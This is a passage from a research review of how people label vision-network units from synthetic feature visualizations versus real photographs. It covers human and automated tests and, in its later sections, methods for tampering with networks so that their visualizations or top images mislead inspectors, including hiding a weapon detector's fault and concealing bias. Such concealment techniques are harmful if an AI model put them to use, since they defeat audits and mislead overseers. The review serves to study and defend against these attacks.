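Borowski and colleagues reply that the test images should be real because the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on real inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images often see it as an advantage that the images don't have to look natural, because the program can then show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If people gained a more precise understanding this way, it should have helped them with real photographs too.

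This is a good reply if the aim is to predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, and a label is partly such a prediction, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find the right label. Suppose a unit detects feathers. Its top photographs will mostly show birds, and someone who thinks the unit detects beaks will still choose the test photograph with a bird in it. They get the right answer with the wrong label because the test photograph includes the same surroundings that made the top photographs ambiguous. A synthetic image that showed only feathers would lead to a better label, but might not improve the score.

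The synthetic reference images also excited the unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried to remove this difference by stopping the synthesis once the response matched that to the photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable, so they could not have served as a fairer comparison.

Borowski and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one method of synthesis and designed the experiments to get the best possible performance from people. In particular, the test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's responses. People might do worse at choosing between two photographs that produce more similar responses.

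### The same test on nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether units are easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. This was reasonable to expect, because a network with more units has less need to store several patterns in one unit, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

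The researchers chose nine networks, seven of them convolutional and two of them vision transformers. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and recruited people on Mechanical Turk until 30 had judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

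With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet. Before the main study, the researchers had decided that a difference between two networks would have to be at least 10 percentage points to matter in practice. They found no improvement that large from larger networks, more training images or newer designs. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but was unrelated to how well people could predict their units from photographs. With synthetic references, people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks.

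The researchers compared real and synthetic references only for the seven convolutional networks, because they considered no existing synthesis method for vision transformers sound enough. People did better with real references for all seven. One was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the kind of network in which unrestricted synthesis produces less static. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful for the same units.

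People's confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost all the networks when the reference images were photographs, but for at most two networks when the images were synthetic. Someone who labels units from synthetic images therefore can't rely on how confident they feel to decide which labels need checking.

The synthesis method may have put the synthetic images at a disadvantage. For each unit, the program looked for the largest weight on the diversity term at which the images still excited the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Choosing the largest weight increases the risk that the images contain features unrelated to the unit. The researchers did this because no single setting worked well for every network, so settings tuned by hand for one network might do better.

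Some units were easy to predict from photographs but hard to predict from synthetic images, and others were the reverse. Scores for the two kinds of image were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern across all of them. How interpretable a unit seems may therefore depend on which kind of image is used to judge it.

### Test photographs with weaker responses

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the concern about extreme test photographs by choosing less extreme ones, with the same references, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. In the first step, they took the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Such a photograph activates the unit more strongly than about 99% of the others do, but in a training set of 1.28 million images, nearly 13,000 activate it more strongly.

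This small change greatly reduced accuracy with real references and brought it almost to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers therefore used only real references when they tested the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy fell further. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were not reliably the easiest in the harder tests.

The harder test might be unfair if a unit's strongest responses formed a separate group with its own meaning. The researchers found no sign of such a group, because the number of images fell smoothly as responses grew stronger. This doesn't fully rule out separate meanings, since two kinds of object can produce overlapping ranges of responses that look smooth together. For example, the unit described earlier responded strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals, and people who saw only the snow could not have predicted the response to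 the animals.

In either case, the scores of 82% and 92% apply only to the ends of a unit's response range. They don't show that people who have studied nine top-activating images can predict how the unit will respond to a typical photograph.

### A program that takes the test

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

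The program compares each test photograph with every reference image. Let q₊ and q₋ be the test photographs with the strong and the weak response, and let E₊ and E₋ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating references. The average similarity of a photograph q to a set E is s(q, E). The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α × [(s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)) − (s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

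Suppose the strongly activating photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has averages of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.30 and −0.10, so the number in square brackets is 0.40. If α is 5, the probability of a correct choice is 88%.

The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already judged. The program's scores then had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers would impose on even a perfect program. The researchers also tested the program's predictions on new units. From the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 in each network with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The 236 people who took the test on these units did better than average on the high-scoring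 units and worse than average on the low-scoring ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks seemed to come from some having many more units that scored close to chance. The nine-network study had found no benefit from newer and more accurate networks, but this much larger comparison suggests a slight decline.

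The main analysis used only photographs as references, so it doesn't add to the comparison with synthetic images. But it strengthens the objection that people may simply be matching pictures. The program only measures how alike the pictures look, without any hypothesis about what the unit detects, and this reproduces most of the variation in human scores. People may still recognise patterns in the images, but they could get similar results without doing so.

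Another reason for caution is that scores change during training. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance on average, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

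### Ruling out the wrong photograph

A person can also pass the test without learning anything from the strongly activating references. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating references and one of the two test photographs show corn. The participant can infer that the unit doesn't detect corn and choose the other photograph. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment described this strategy, so the second experiment included layouts without weakly activating images.

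To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues repeated trials from the nine-network study but replaced the top-activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000). These images contain almost no information about what excites the unit, so people who relied on them would have been right half the time. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance.

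The shortcut therefore raises scores by different amounts for different networks. In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's control result, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

Subtraction may overcorrect, because people who recognise the pattern don't need the shortcut of ruling out the wrong photograph. Suppose people recognise the pattern in some trials, rule out the wrong photograph in some, and guess in the rest. A score of 60% in the control means that they ruled out the wrong photograph in 20% of trials and guessed in the other 80%. If recognising the pattern and ruling out the wrong photograph are independent, ResNet-50 would have scored 79% without the shortcut and ViT-B/32 would have scored 78%. On this estimate, the two networks are about equally easy to understand, which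 fits the original conclusion that newer designs don't help.

The automated score has the same weakness. In the example with DreamSim, 0.15 of the 0.40 comes from the weakly activating references, because the wrong photograph looks more like them than the right one does. The program would therefore favour the right photograph even if both were equally similar to the strongly activating references.

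The control used only real images, so it doesn't show how often people could rule out the wrong photograph with synthetic ones. But the same calculation gives a rough idea of what the shortcut does to the comparison, if we assume that it works as often for GoogLeNet as for ResNet-50:

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Without the shortcut, if it helps equally with both kinds | 90% | 78% |
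| Without the shortcut, if it helps only with real images | 90% | 82% |

If the shortcut helps equally with both kinds of image, removing it makes the gap slightly larger, because people who see synthetic images recognise the pattern less often and so benefit more from ruling out the wrong answer. If it helps only with real images, removing it shrinks the gap from 10 points to 8. For the shortcut to explain the whole gap, people would have needed to score about 78% from the real weakly activating images alone, but Colin and colleagues measured 60%.

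The advantage of real images doesn't depend on the shortcut. When people in the second experiment saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, the shortcut wasn't available, but they still did better with a photograph (73% correct) than with a synthetic image (about 64%). The shortcut does make the absolute scores in these studies too high as measures of understanding.

### Newer synthetic images

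All these comparisons used versions of the 2017 recipe from *Feature Visualization*. Newer methods produce more natural images, so they might help people more.

Fel and colleagues tested 174 people on images made with MACO, a method that fixes the balance of coarse and fine detail in an image. The units were outputs of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for 19 classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". People saw two copies of one photograph, with a different part covered in each, and judged which copy would produce the stronger response from the unit for a given class. Three groups first saw four synthetic images for that class. One group's images came from the 2017 method, another's from MACO with transparent areas, and the third's from MACO without them. A fourth group saw no reference images.

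In a pilot study, people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. In the main study, people who saw images from the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better than people who saw no reference images. Both MACO groups did significantly better than either of those groups.

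Compared with having no references, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with transparent areas and 2.5 without them. Someone who was right 60% of the time without references would be right about 75% or 79% of the time with them. The difference between the two versions was not significant.

MACO therefore improves on the older method, at least for output units. But no group saw real photographs, so the experiment can't show whether MACO images help people as much as photographs do. It also didn't include hidden units, which are harder to recognise because they have no class names.

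In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, replacing some of the photographs with MACO images lowered accuracy, which is some indirect evidence on hidden units. Using only MACO images could give a different result, because people would not have to compare pictures in two styles.

VITAL's images are a good candidate for the same forced-choice test. CLIP recognised the class in them almost as often as in real photographs, but that score can't replace the test, because a person could recognise everything in a synthetic image and still fail to predict which of two photographs excites a hidden unit more.

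## Do synthetic images show causes that real images hide?

A person can predict which photographs excite a unit without knowing what causes the response, because the cause usually appears with other things. *Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images are valuable because optimisation separates the cause of a response from what accompanies it. If so, synthetic images could lead to better labels even though people scored 82% with synthetic references and 92% with real ones in the first forced-choice experiment.

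### An eye or a whole face

Suppose that one unit responds to a dog's eyes and another to its whole face. Three scores, each from 0 to 1, measure how clearly an image shows eyes, a snout and fur. The eye unit's response is 10 × eyes. The face unit's response is (4 × eyes) + (3 × snout) + (3 × fur).

A clear photograph of a dog's face scores 1 for every feature, so both units respond with 10. Photographs that show a dog's eyes nearly always show its snout and fur too, so both units will respond most strongly to much the same photographs. Masks may not help tell the units apart, because one square of a late activation map can cover most of a face.

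Activation maximisation starts from noise, which contains none of these features. For the eye unit, the gradient is 10 for eyes and 0 for the snout and fur, so the program draws eyes, and adding a snout would not increase the activation. For the face unit, the gradient is 4 for eyes, 3 for the snout and 3 for fur, so the program draws all three. The two synthetic images should suggest different labels.

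In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah discusses unit 409 in layer mixed4b of GoogLeNet. The photographs that excite this unit suggest the label "dog head", but it might respond only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. Its synthetic image combines a snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure, which Olah takes as confirmation that "dog head" is closer to the truth.

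The image is good evidence that all three features raise the response, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. If the response were (9 × snout) + (0.5 × eyes) + (0.5 × fur), drawing all three would still raise it, although "snout" would be a better label.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) makes the causal claim most explicitly, stating that every pixel that differs from the starting noise is there because it made the unit respond more strongly. That claim is too strong for most synthetic images, because penalties and diversity terms also change pixels. When the researchers used a diversity term, extra patterns appeared that they thought probably lay outside the area that affects the unit.

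Photographs can also separate what a unit responds to from what usually appears with it, if the dataset has enough images where one appears without the other. The article studies 15 GoogLeNet units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. This pattern often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurry background. But the top photographs for one unit included the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, where the change occurs within a single object, which is evidence against labelling the unit "edge of an object".

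### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. They reasoned that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the response changes when a square covers part of a photograph.

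They chose 18 GoogLeNet units at random, two from each of nine layers. For each unit, they took photographs that excited it most and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a 90 by 90 pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. A program tried every position for the square and placed it where the unit's response was lowest in one copy and highest in the other. People had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

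If the unit detects dog faces, for example, one square might cover the dog's head and the other a patch of lawn. The right answer is the copy with the lawn covered.

The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five groups, which saw different reference images:

| Group | Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No images | 60% |
| Synthetic | Nine images made with the 2017 recipe | 67–68% |
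| Real | Nine top-activating photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Nine photographs, each blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |

The paper gives 68% for synthetic images in its abstract and 67% in its results. Every group with references did significantly better than the group without them, but the kind of reference made no significant difference.

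Even the benefit of having references was small. People without references were right 60% of the time. If references either made the correct answer clear or had no effect, they made it clear in only about one trial in six.

Careless workers probably don't explain this. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, although they had designed it and saw the same trials several times. The researchers had also repeated the earlier forced-choice test, with two different photographs in each trial, on 260 crowd workers. These workers were 84% accurate with real references and 65% accurate with synthetic ones, so crowd workers can use photographs well in some tasks.

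Real reference images lost their advantage when the test images were two copies of the same photograph. Matching images by their overall look is much less useful in that case, so the result supports the suspicion that people in the earlier test did well with photographs partly because they were matching similar scenes.

### Disagreement between people and between units

People who saw the same trial often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average values were no higher than 0.40. If two people each choose the left-hand copy half the time, they will agree in 50% of trials by chance, and a kappa of 0.40 means they agree in 70%.

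Agreement was relatively low among people who saw synthetic images. The researchers suggest that people use photographs more consistently because they are more familiar with them.

Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference image. It was close to the average for many units, high for a few, and clearly below chance for one. One unit with high accuracy, near the end of the network, seemed to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern visible in both the reference images and the test photographs. For one of the units with low accuracy, neither the reference images nor the test photographs made it clear what the unit detected.

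### Why the sharp patches didn't help

The blurred references should have had an advantage, because they showed people which part of each photograph mattered to the unit, and people had to judge the same thing in the test. The researchers made them with almost the same search as the test images, keeping a patch of the same size sharp in the position where the partly blurred photograph excited the unit most.

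This didn't raise accuracy, so finding the important region in the references probably wasn't people's main difficulty. They may already have been able to find it by looking for what the nine ordinary photographs had in common. Or they may have recognised the pattern but been unable to tell which square hid more of it in the test photograph. The two researchers' modest scores fit this second explanation.

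A sharp patch also can't separate features that lie close together. It covers about 16% of the photograph, enough to include a dog's eyes, snout and fur, so a person could be as unsure between "eye" and "face" as with the whole photograph.

The mixed references combined precise synthetic images with familiar photographs. They did no better than either kind alone, which is some evidence that the two don't complement each other. But the total stayed at nine, so people saw fewer images of each kind. Finding out what synthetic images add would also have required testing nine photographs plus some synthetic images.

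### Could the test have missed a real difference?

The squares were so large that the test distinguished poorly between features that cause a unit's response and features that merely appear alongside them. Suppose a square covers a dog's whole head in one copy and grass in the other. A person who thinks the unit detects eyes and a person who thinks it detects faces will both choose the copy with the grass covered. A synthetic image could therefore have taught one of them the right label without improving the score. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size and shape limits how precisely they can cover whatever drives the response.

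People could also guess some answers from the test photographs alone. Three of the researchers, without seeing any reference images, chose the copy that left the main object more visible and guessed when there was no clear main object. They averaged 63%, and a majority vote of their answers scored 70%, higher than any group of crowd workers. Choosing the copy that left the more varied patch of the photograph visible also scored 63%. Reference images can't improve the result when they support the answer a person would have guessed anyway.

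In other trials, the unit responded almost equally to both copies. The difference in response varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was larger. The researchers measured each unit's response as the average of its activation map. If a unit detects grass and grass fills the photograph, a square will lower that average by about the same amount wherever it goes, so a person who knows exactly what the unit detects could still have to guess.

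The study was also too small to detect a modest advantage. Its margins of error (two standard errors) were 4 points for synthetic images and 3 to 5 points for the other kinds, so the margin for a difference between two groups was about 5 or 6 points. The study might well have missed a true difference of 5 points between synthetic images and photographs, in either direction. That difference would be large compared with the 7 points that people gained from having references at all. The sample of 18 units adds further uncertainty.

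A carefully designed test with covered patches can detect differences between kinds of image. In the test of MACO images by Fel and colleagues, the squares gave fewer clues to the answer, and each person completed 57 trials instead of 18. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as high with MACO images as with images from the 2017 recipe, depending on the version of MACO.

The results of the 2021 study are therefore evidence against a large practical advantage for synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe. They are much weaker evidence on whether such images can distinguish an eye detector from a face detector, because few trials probably depended on that distinction.

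### What do synthetic images add to photographs?

Photographs alone might be enough. Researchers usually check synthetic images against photographs anyway, photographs are easy to collect, and people predict a unit's response at least as well with them as with synthetic images. Published synthetic images may also make the method look better than it is, because researchers tend to choose clear examples.

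The usual reply is that synthetic images can supplement photographs. When the photographs that activate a unit most strongly fit two labels equally well, a synthetic image may suggest which label to test, as the varied images did for the fur detector.

This is a weaker claim than that synthetic images are better, and average scores are a poor test of it. Suppose adding synthetic images corrects the labels of one unit in ten and raises accuracy for those units from 60% to 90%. Average accuracy over all units would rise by only 3 points, which the 2021 study could easily have missed. Hundreds of corrected labels would still matter to someone labelling thousands of units.

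The evidence that synthetic images correct labels comes mostly from examples that researchers selected. To measure how often such corrections happen, they would need to choose units at random, have people label them from photographs, and then check whether adding synthetic images makes the labels better or worse.

### Separating features that occur together

A better test of causes would use images in which the competing features come apart. For the two units described earlier, the responses would be:

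| Image | Eye unit | Face unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 10 | 10 |
| Eyes alone | 10 | 4 |
| Face with the eyes removed | 0 | 6 |

The whole face doesn't distinguish between the units, but either of the other images does. In a forced-choice test, people could study real or synthetic references and then choose between "eyes alone" and "face with the eyes removed". The unit's measured response would determine the right answer. People who see no references should score about 50%, to ensure that the photographs alone don't reveal the answer. If scores varied as much as in the 2021 study, reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 100 people per group. Testing many more than 18 units would make the result more general.

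For simple features, researchers can draw the images they need. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports tests with patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, rotated to different angles and with varying contrast between fine and coarse. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles. Since the drawings contained no objects, this shows that the units don't need an object's edge. *Curve Detectors* used drawings in the same way to separate curves from sharp corners.

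More complex features require edited or generated pictures. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to make realistic pictures that raise or lower a chosen neuron's response. The program adjusts the starting noise and the numerical code for the prompt, so nobody has to describe the feature in words first. Augustin and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 neurons that earlier researchers had labelled as spurious, meaning that the neurons respond to something that accompanies the object instead of the object itself. One of these neurons was associated with fiddler crabs. They compared pictures that raised its response with pictures that lowered it, and linked the neuron to sand.

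This is close to the right kind of evidence, because crabs and sand often appear in the same photographs. But Stable Diffusion, like other generators, may add other beach features along with the sand. It would be more conclusive to measure the neuron's response to sand without a crab and to a crab without sand.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes another method that combines real and synthetic evidence, which starts from a real photograph and exaggerates the parts that excite a feature. A setting controls how close the result stays to the original. The changed areas can show what the feature responds to in that photograph. But if the photograph has nothing to do with the feature, the method may make large changes that add it. Someone who saw only the result could wrongly conclude that the original photograph contained the feature.

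Labelling agents such as MAIA and the one in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* can make edits like these themselves. *AnyBottle* usefully has its labelling model report whether experiments confirmed the cause or the label is based only on top-activating examples. But the instructions also let the model skip the experiments if the examples already seem decisive, and photographs can seem most decisive when two features always appear together.

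## Can synthetic or real images mislead about a unit?

A synthetic image leads to a correct label only if whatever excites the unit in that image also excites it in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that this condition fails, measured how well it holds in an ordinary network, and worked out mathematically when it must hold.

### Altering a network to change its synthetic images

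Both alterations depend on synthetic images being easy to tell from photographs. Activation maximisation starts with noise, and none of the images it produces, including the final one, looks like a photograph. A network can therefore respond one way to photographs and another way to every image used in activation maximisation.

For a "fooling circuit", the researchers added a small classifier to GoogLeNet that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. It classified 99.5% of new images correctly. Further units use its output to pass on one of two signals. For example, if the signal for photographs comes from a unit that responds to feathers and the signal for synthetic images comes from one that responds to doughnuts, the combined unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. When the researchers used this circuit to give every output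 unit another unit's synthetic image, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method uses "silent units", which don't respond to any training photograph. They respond to synthetic images because these usually excite a network much more strongly than photographs do. After the researchers added silent units to a hidden layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units in the layer had almost the same synthetic image, and accuracy did not change. The method also worked on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where it lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

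Anyone who inspects the network's design can find these added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid adding parts by fine-tuning an existing network (training it further). They change how a unit responds to images between the starting noise and a chosen picture, so that each step of the synthesis leads towards that picture. A second training goal keeps the responses to real images unchanged.

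They tested this on ResNet-50's output unit for wolf spiders, using a picture of a Dalmatian and a tennis ball as the target. The new synthetic images showed the Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, but arranged differently. The unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

Larger networks were easier to manipulate without an obvious loss of accuracy. Among 16 small image classifiers, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points and the widest lost 2 to 5. The tests on convolutional networks used only output units, so they are indirect evidence about hidden units.

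A case study on a vision transformer shows why someone might manipulate a feature's synthetic image. The researchers trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then changed the synthetic image for its assault-rifle feature into a picture of a penguin. An inspector who saw only synthetic images would have missed the fault.

### Does an ordinary network process both kinds of image alike?

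Geirhos and colleagues also studied an unaltered GoogLeNet. They picked ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each class's output unit. They used a rank correlation to measure how similar each layer's responses to a synthetic image were to its responses to a photograph of the same class.

The results were rescaled so that 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class. Suppose the correlation is 0.10 between photographs of a cat and an airplane, 0.30 between photographs of two cats, and 0.14 between a photograph of a cat and a synthetic image of a cat. The synthetic image then scores (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.2.

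The scores were close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a synthetic cat as to a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs, and suggest this may be why people predict responses better from real images.

Unfamiliar subjects don't explain the synthetic images' low scores. The researchers recalculated the two reference points with photographs from other datasets, including one with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

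Feature positions might explain some of the low correlations. The correlation compares responses at matching positions, so a synthetic cat with eyes in unusual places can score badly even if it excites the same units as a real cat. Comparing each unit's maximum response would avoid this problem. The test also covered only ten classes, one network and the 2017 recipe.

A label can be correct even if the network processes the two kinds of image differently. A dog-head detector might respond to a synthetic dog through one set of earlier units and to a photographed dog through another, and "dog head" would describe both responses. The result is a good reason to check labels against photographs, but it doesn't show how many labels from synthetic images are wrong.

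### What the strongest response can't determine

The theoretical part of the study concerns the case where the synthesis works perfectly. Someone knows exactly which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and how large those responses are, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new image.

One simple strategy is to guess the midpoint every time. This guess is never wrong by more than

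(highest response − lowest response) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because every strategy has an error at least this large on some unit with the same two extreme images.

Two units can respond most and least to the same images but differ widely on images in between. Suppose an image is a single pixel, and both units respond with 0 to black and 10 to white. As the pixel brightens, the first unit's response stays near 0 until mid-grey and then climbs to 10, while the second unit's response climbs to nearly 10 by mid-grey and then rises only slightly. A person who sees only the black and white images has to make the same prediction for both units. At mid-grey the true responses are about 0 and 10, so any prediction is wrong by about 5 or more for at least one unit.

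Knowing more about the unit often doesn't help. The result still holds if the response can only rise, or only fall, as pixels brighten. If the response is a convex function of the image (its graph never bends downwards), the unavoidable error falls from half to a quarter of the range. Accurate prediction becomes possible if the response is constant or a straight-line function of a single input number, but a colour photograph 224 pixels wide contains about 150,000 numbers.

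The theorem proves that units exist for which the prediction would fail, but not that ordinary training often produces them. People still do better than chance in forced-choice tests with synthetic references. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem, because people's expectations may happen to suit the units that training produces. How often they do is an open question.

They also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people tended to make better predictions for those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the synthesis (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole path from the starting image to the final one, showed no relationship with how well people predicted.

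The theorem's argument extends to top-activating photographs, so it isn't a reason to prefer photographs over synthetic images. Two units can share the same top ten photographs and respond very differently to the rest.

### Changing the top-activating photographs

Fine-tuning can also change which photographs excite a unit most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues did this for all the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at once. One attack lowered each unit's response to its original top ten photographs, and another raised the responses to photographs of goldfish. Both attacks also trained the network to preserve its original predictions, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

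After the second attack, photographs of goldfish filled some or all of the top ten places for many units. The rest of each ranking changed much less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an unchanged ranking and 0 for an unrelated one, averaged 0.65, so about 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order. For many of these units, "goldfish" would therefore poorly describe most of the responses.

The synthetic images barely changed. One still suggested cats, although most of the unit's top photographs now showed goldfish. This doesn't prove that synthetic images are harder to manipulate, because the attack wasn't designed to change them.

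The researchers also used fine-tuning to hide bias. They chose 200 units near AlexNet's output that MILAN, the labelling program, had described in terms related to people, and made the units' responses to men and women more alike. For one unit, the balance between the two groups in the top 30 photographs almost doubled. The network itself remained biased. Its accuracy in recognising male and female baseball players differed by 76.9 percentage points before fine-tuning and 73.1 afterwards.

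A later attack, ProxPulse, changes both kinds of evidence at once. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, fine-tuned AlexNet to respond strongly to two chosen photographs and slightly altered versions of them. Most units in the attacked layer then had the same top photographs and nearly the same synthetic images. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

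Whether these images mislead depends on the layer. In the last convolutional layer, about 87% of pairs of photographs kept their order, so the units still behaved much as before, but the new images did not show this. In the layer before it, only about 36% of pairs kept their order. Those units had changed a great deal, so a label based on the old images might no longer have fitted them.

ProxPulse may also be less effective in other cases. When Bareeva and colleagues tried it on the wolf-spider unit, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0% with one setting and to 58.5% with another. The synthetic images still did not resemble the target.

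### The same unit in different datasets

Even unedited photographs can mislead, because a unit's top images depend on which images the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in BERT, a language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

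Each set alone suggested a clear label. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also asked two annotators to look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random groups.

The figure was 82% for groups of sentences that most excited a random combination of neurons, so a consistent theme was not evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. The researchers attribute the themes to BERT responding similarly to similar sentences, which means the sentences at the extreme of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers a different part of the language, so the extremes differ between datasets. Annotator error may also contribute.

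The illusion may be weaker in convolutional networks. Bau and colleagues showed with a rotation test that single units in these networks match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, report a related effect in a ResNet18 trained on scenes. They ran Network Dissection with two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. With both collections, 123 units near the output received a label that passed the usual cut-off. The two labels were very different for 60 units according to the main text, and for 69 according to the fuller list in the appendix. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

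Polysemantic units could explain such pairs of labels, but only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both labels, so the researchers conclude that most of the units are not polysemantic. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a very rare concept can't reach the cut-off. If horses cover less than 0.02% of a dataset's area, the IoU stays below the cut-off of 0.04 even when the unit's mask, which covers about 0.5% of the area, includes every horse. Some concepts are much rarer in one dataset than in another. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

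This experiment shows that a label can depend heavily on the dataset, even when nobody has altered the network. It doesn't show how often people would name different themes, because it compared labels from a fixed list, not top-activating images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to the network's training images. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets, which would also reveal responses to images missing from one narrow dataset.

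### Which errors would the other kind of image reveal?

The table compares these cases:

| Cause | Needs tampering? | Synthetic images | Top-activating photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuits and silent units | Yes | Misleading | Unchanged |
| Gradient Slingshots | Yes | Misleading | Mostly unchanged |
| Attacks on top-activating photographs | Yes | Mostly unchanged | Misleading |
| ProxPulse | Yes | Can mislead | Can mislead |
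| Narrow dataset | No | Usually unaffected | Can mislead |

For most of these causes, comparing the synthetic and real images would reveal a conflict. Bareeva and colleagues propose this comparison as a defence against their own attack. After they manipulated the wolf-spider unit, about 72 of its top 100 photographs stayed the same. But the top photograph was now a Dalmatian, so someone who checked only that one would have wrongly concluded that the synthetic and real images agreed. The defence also needs suitable test photographs, and may work less well on images unlike the training data.

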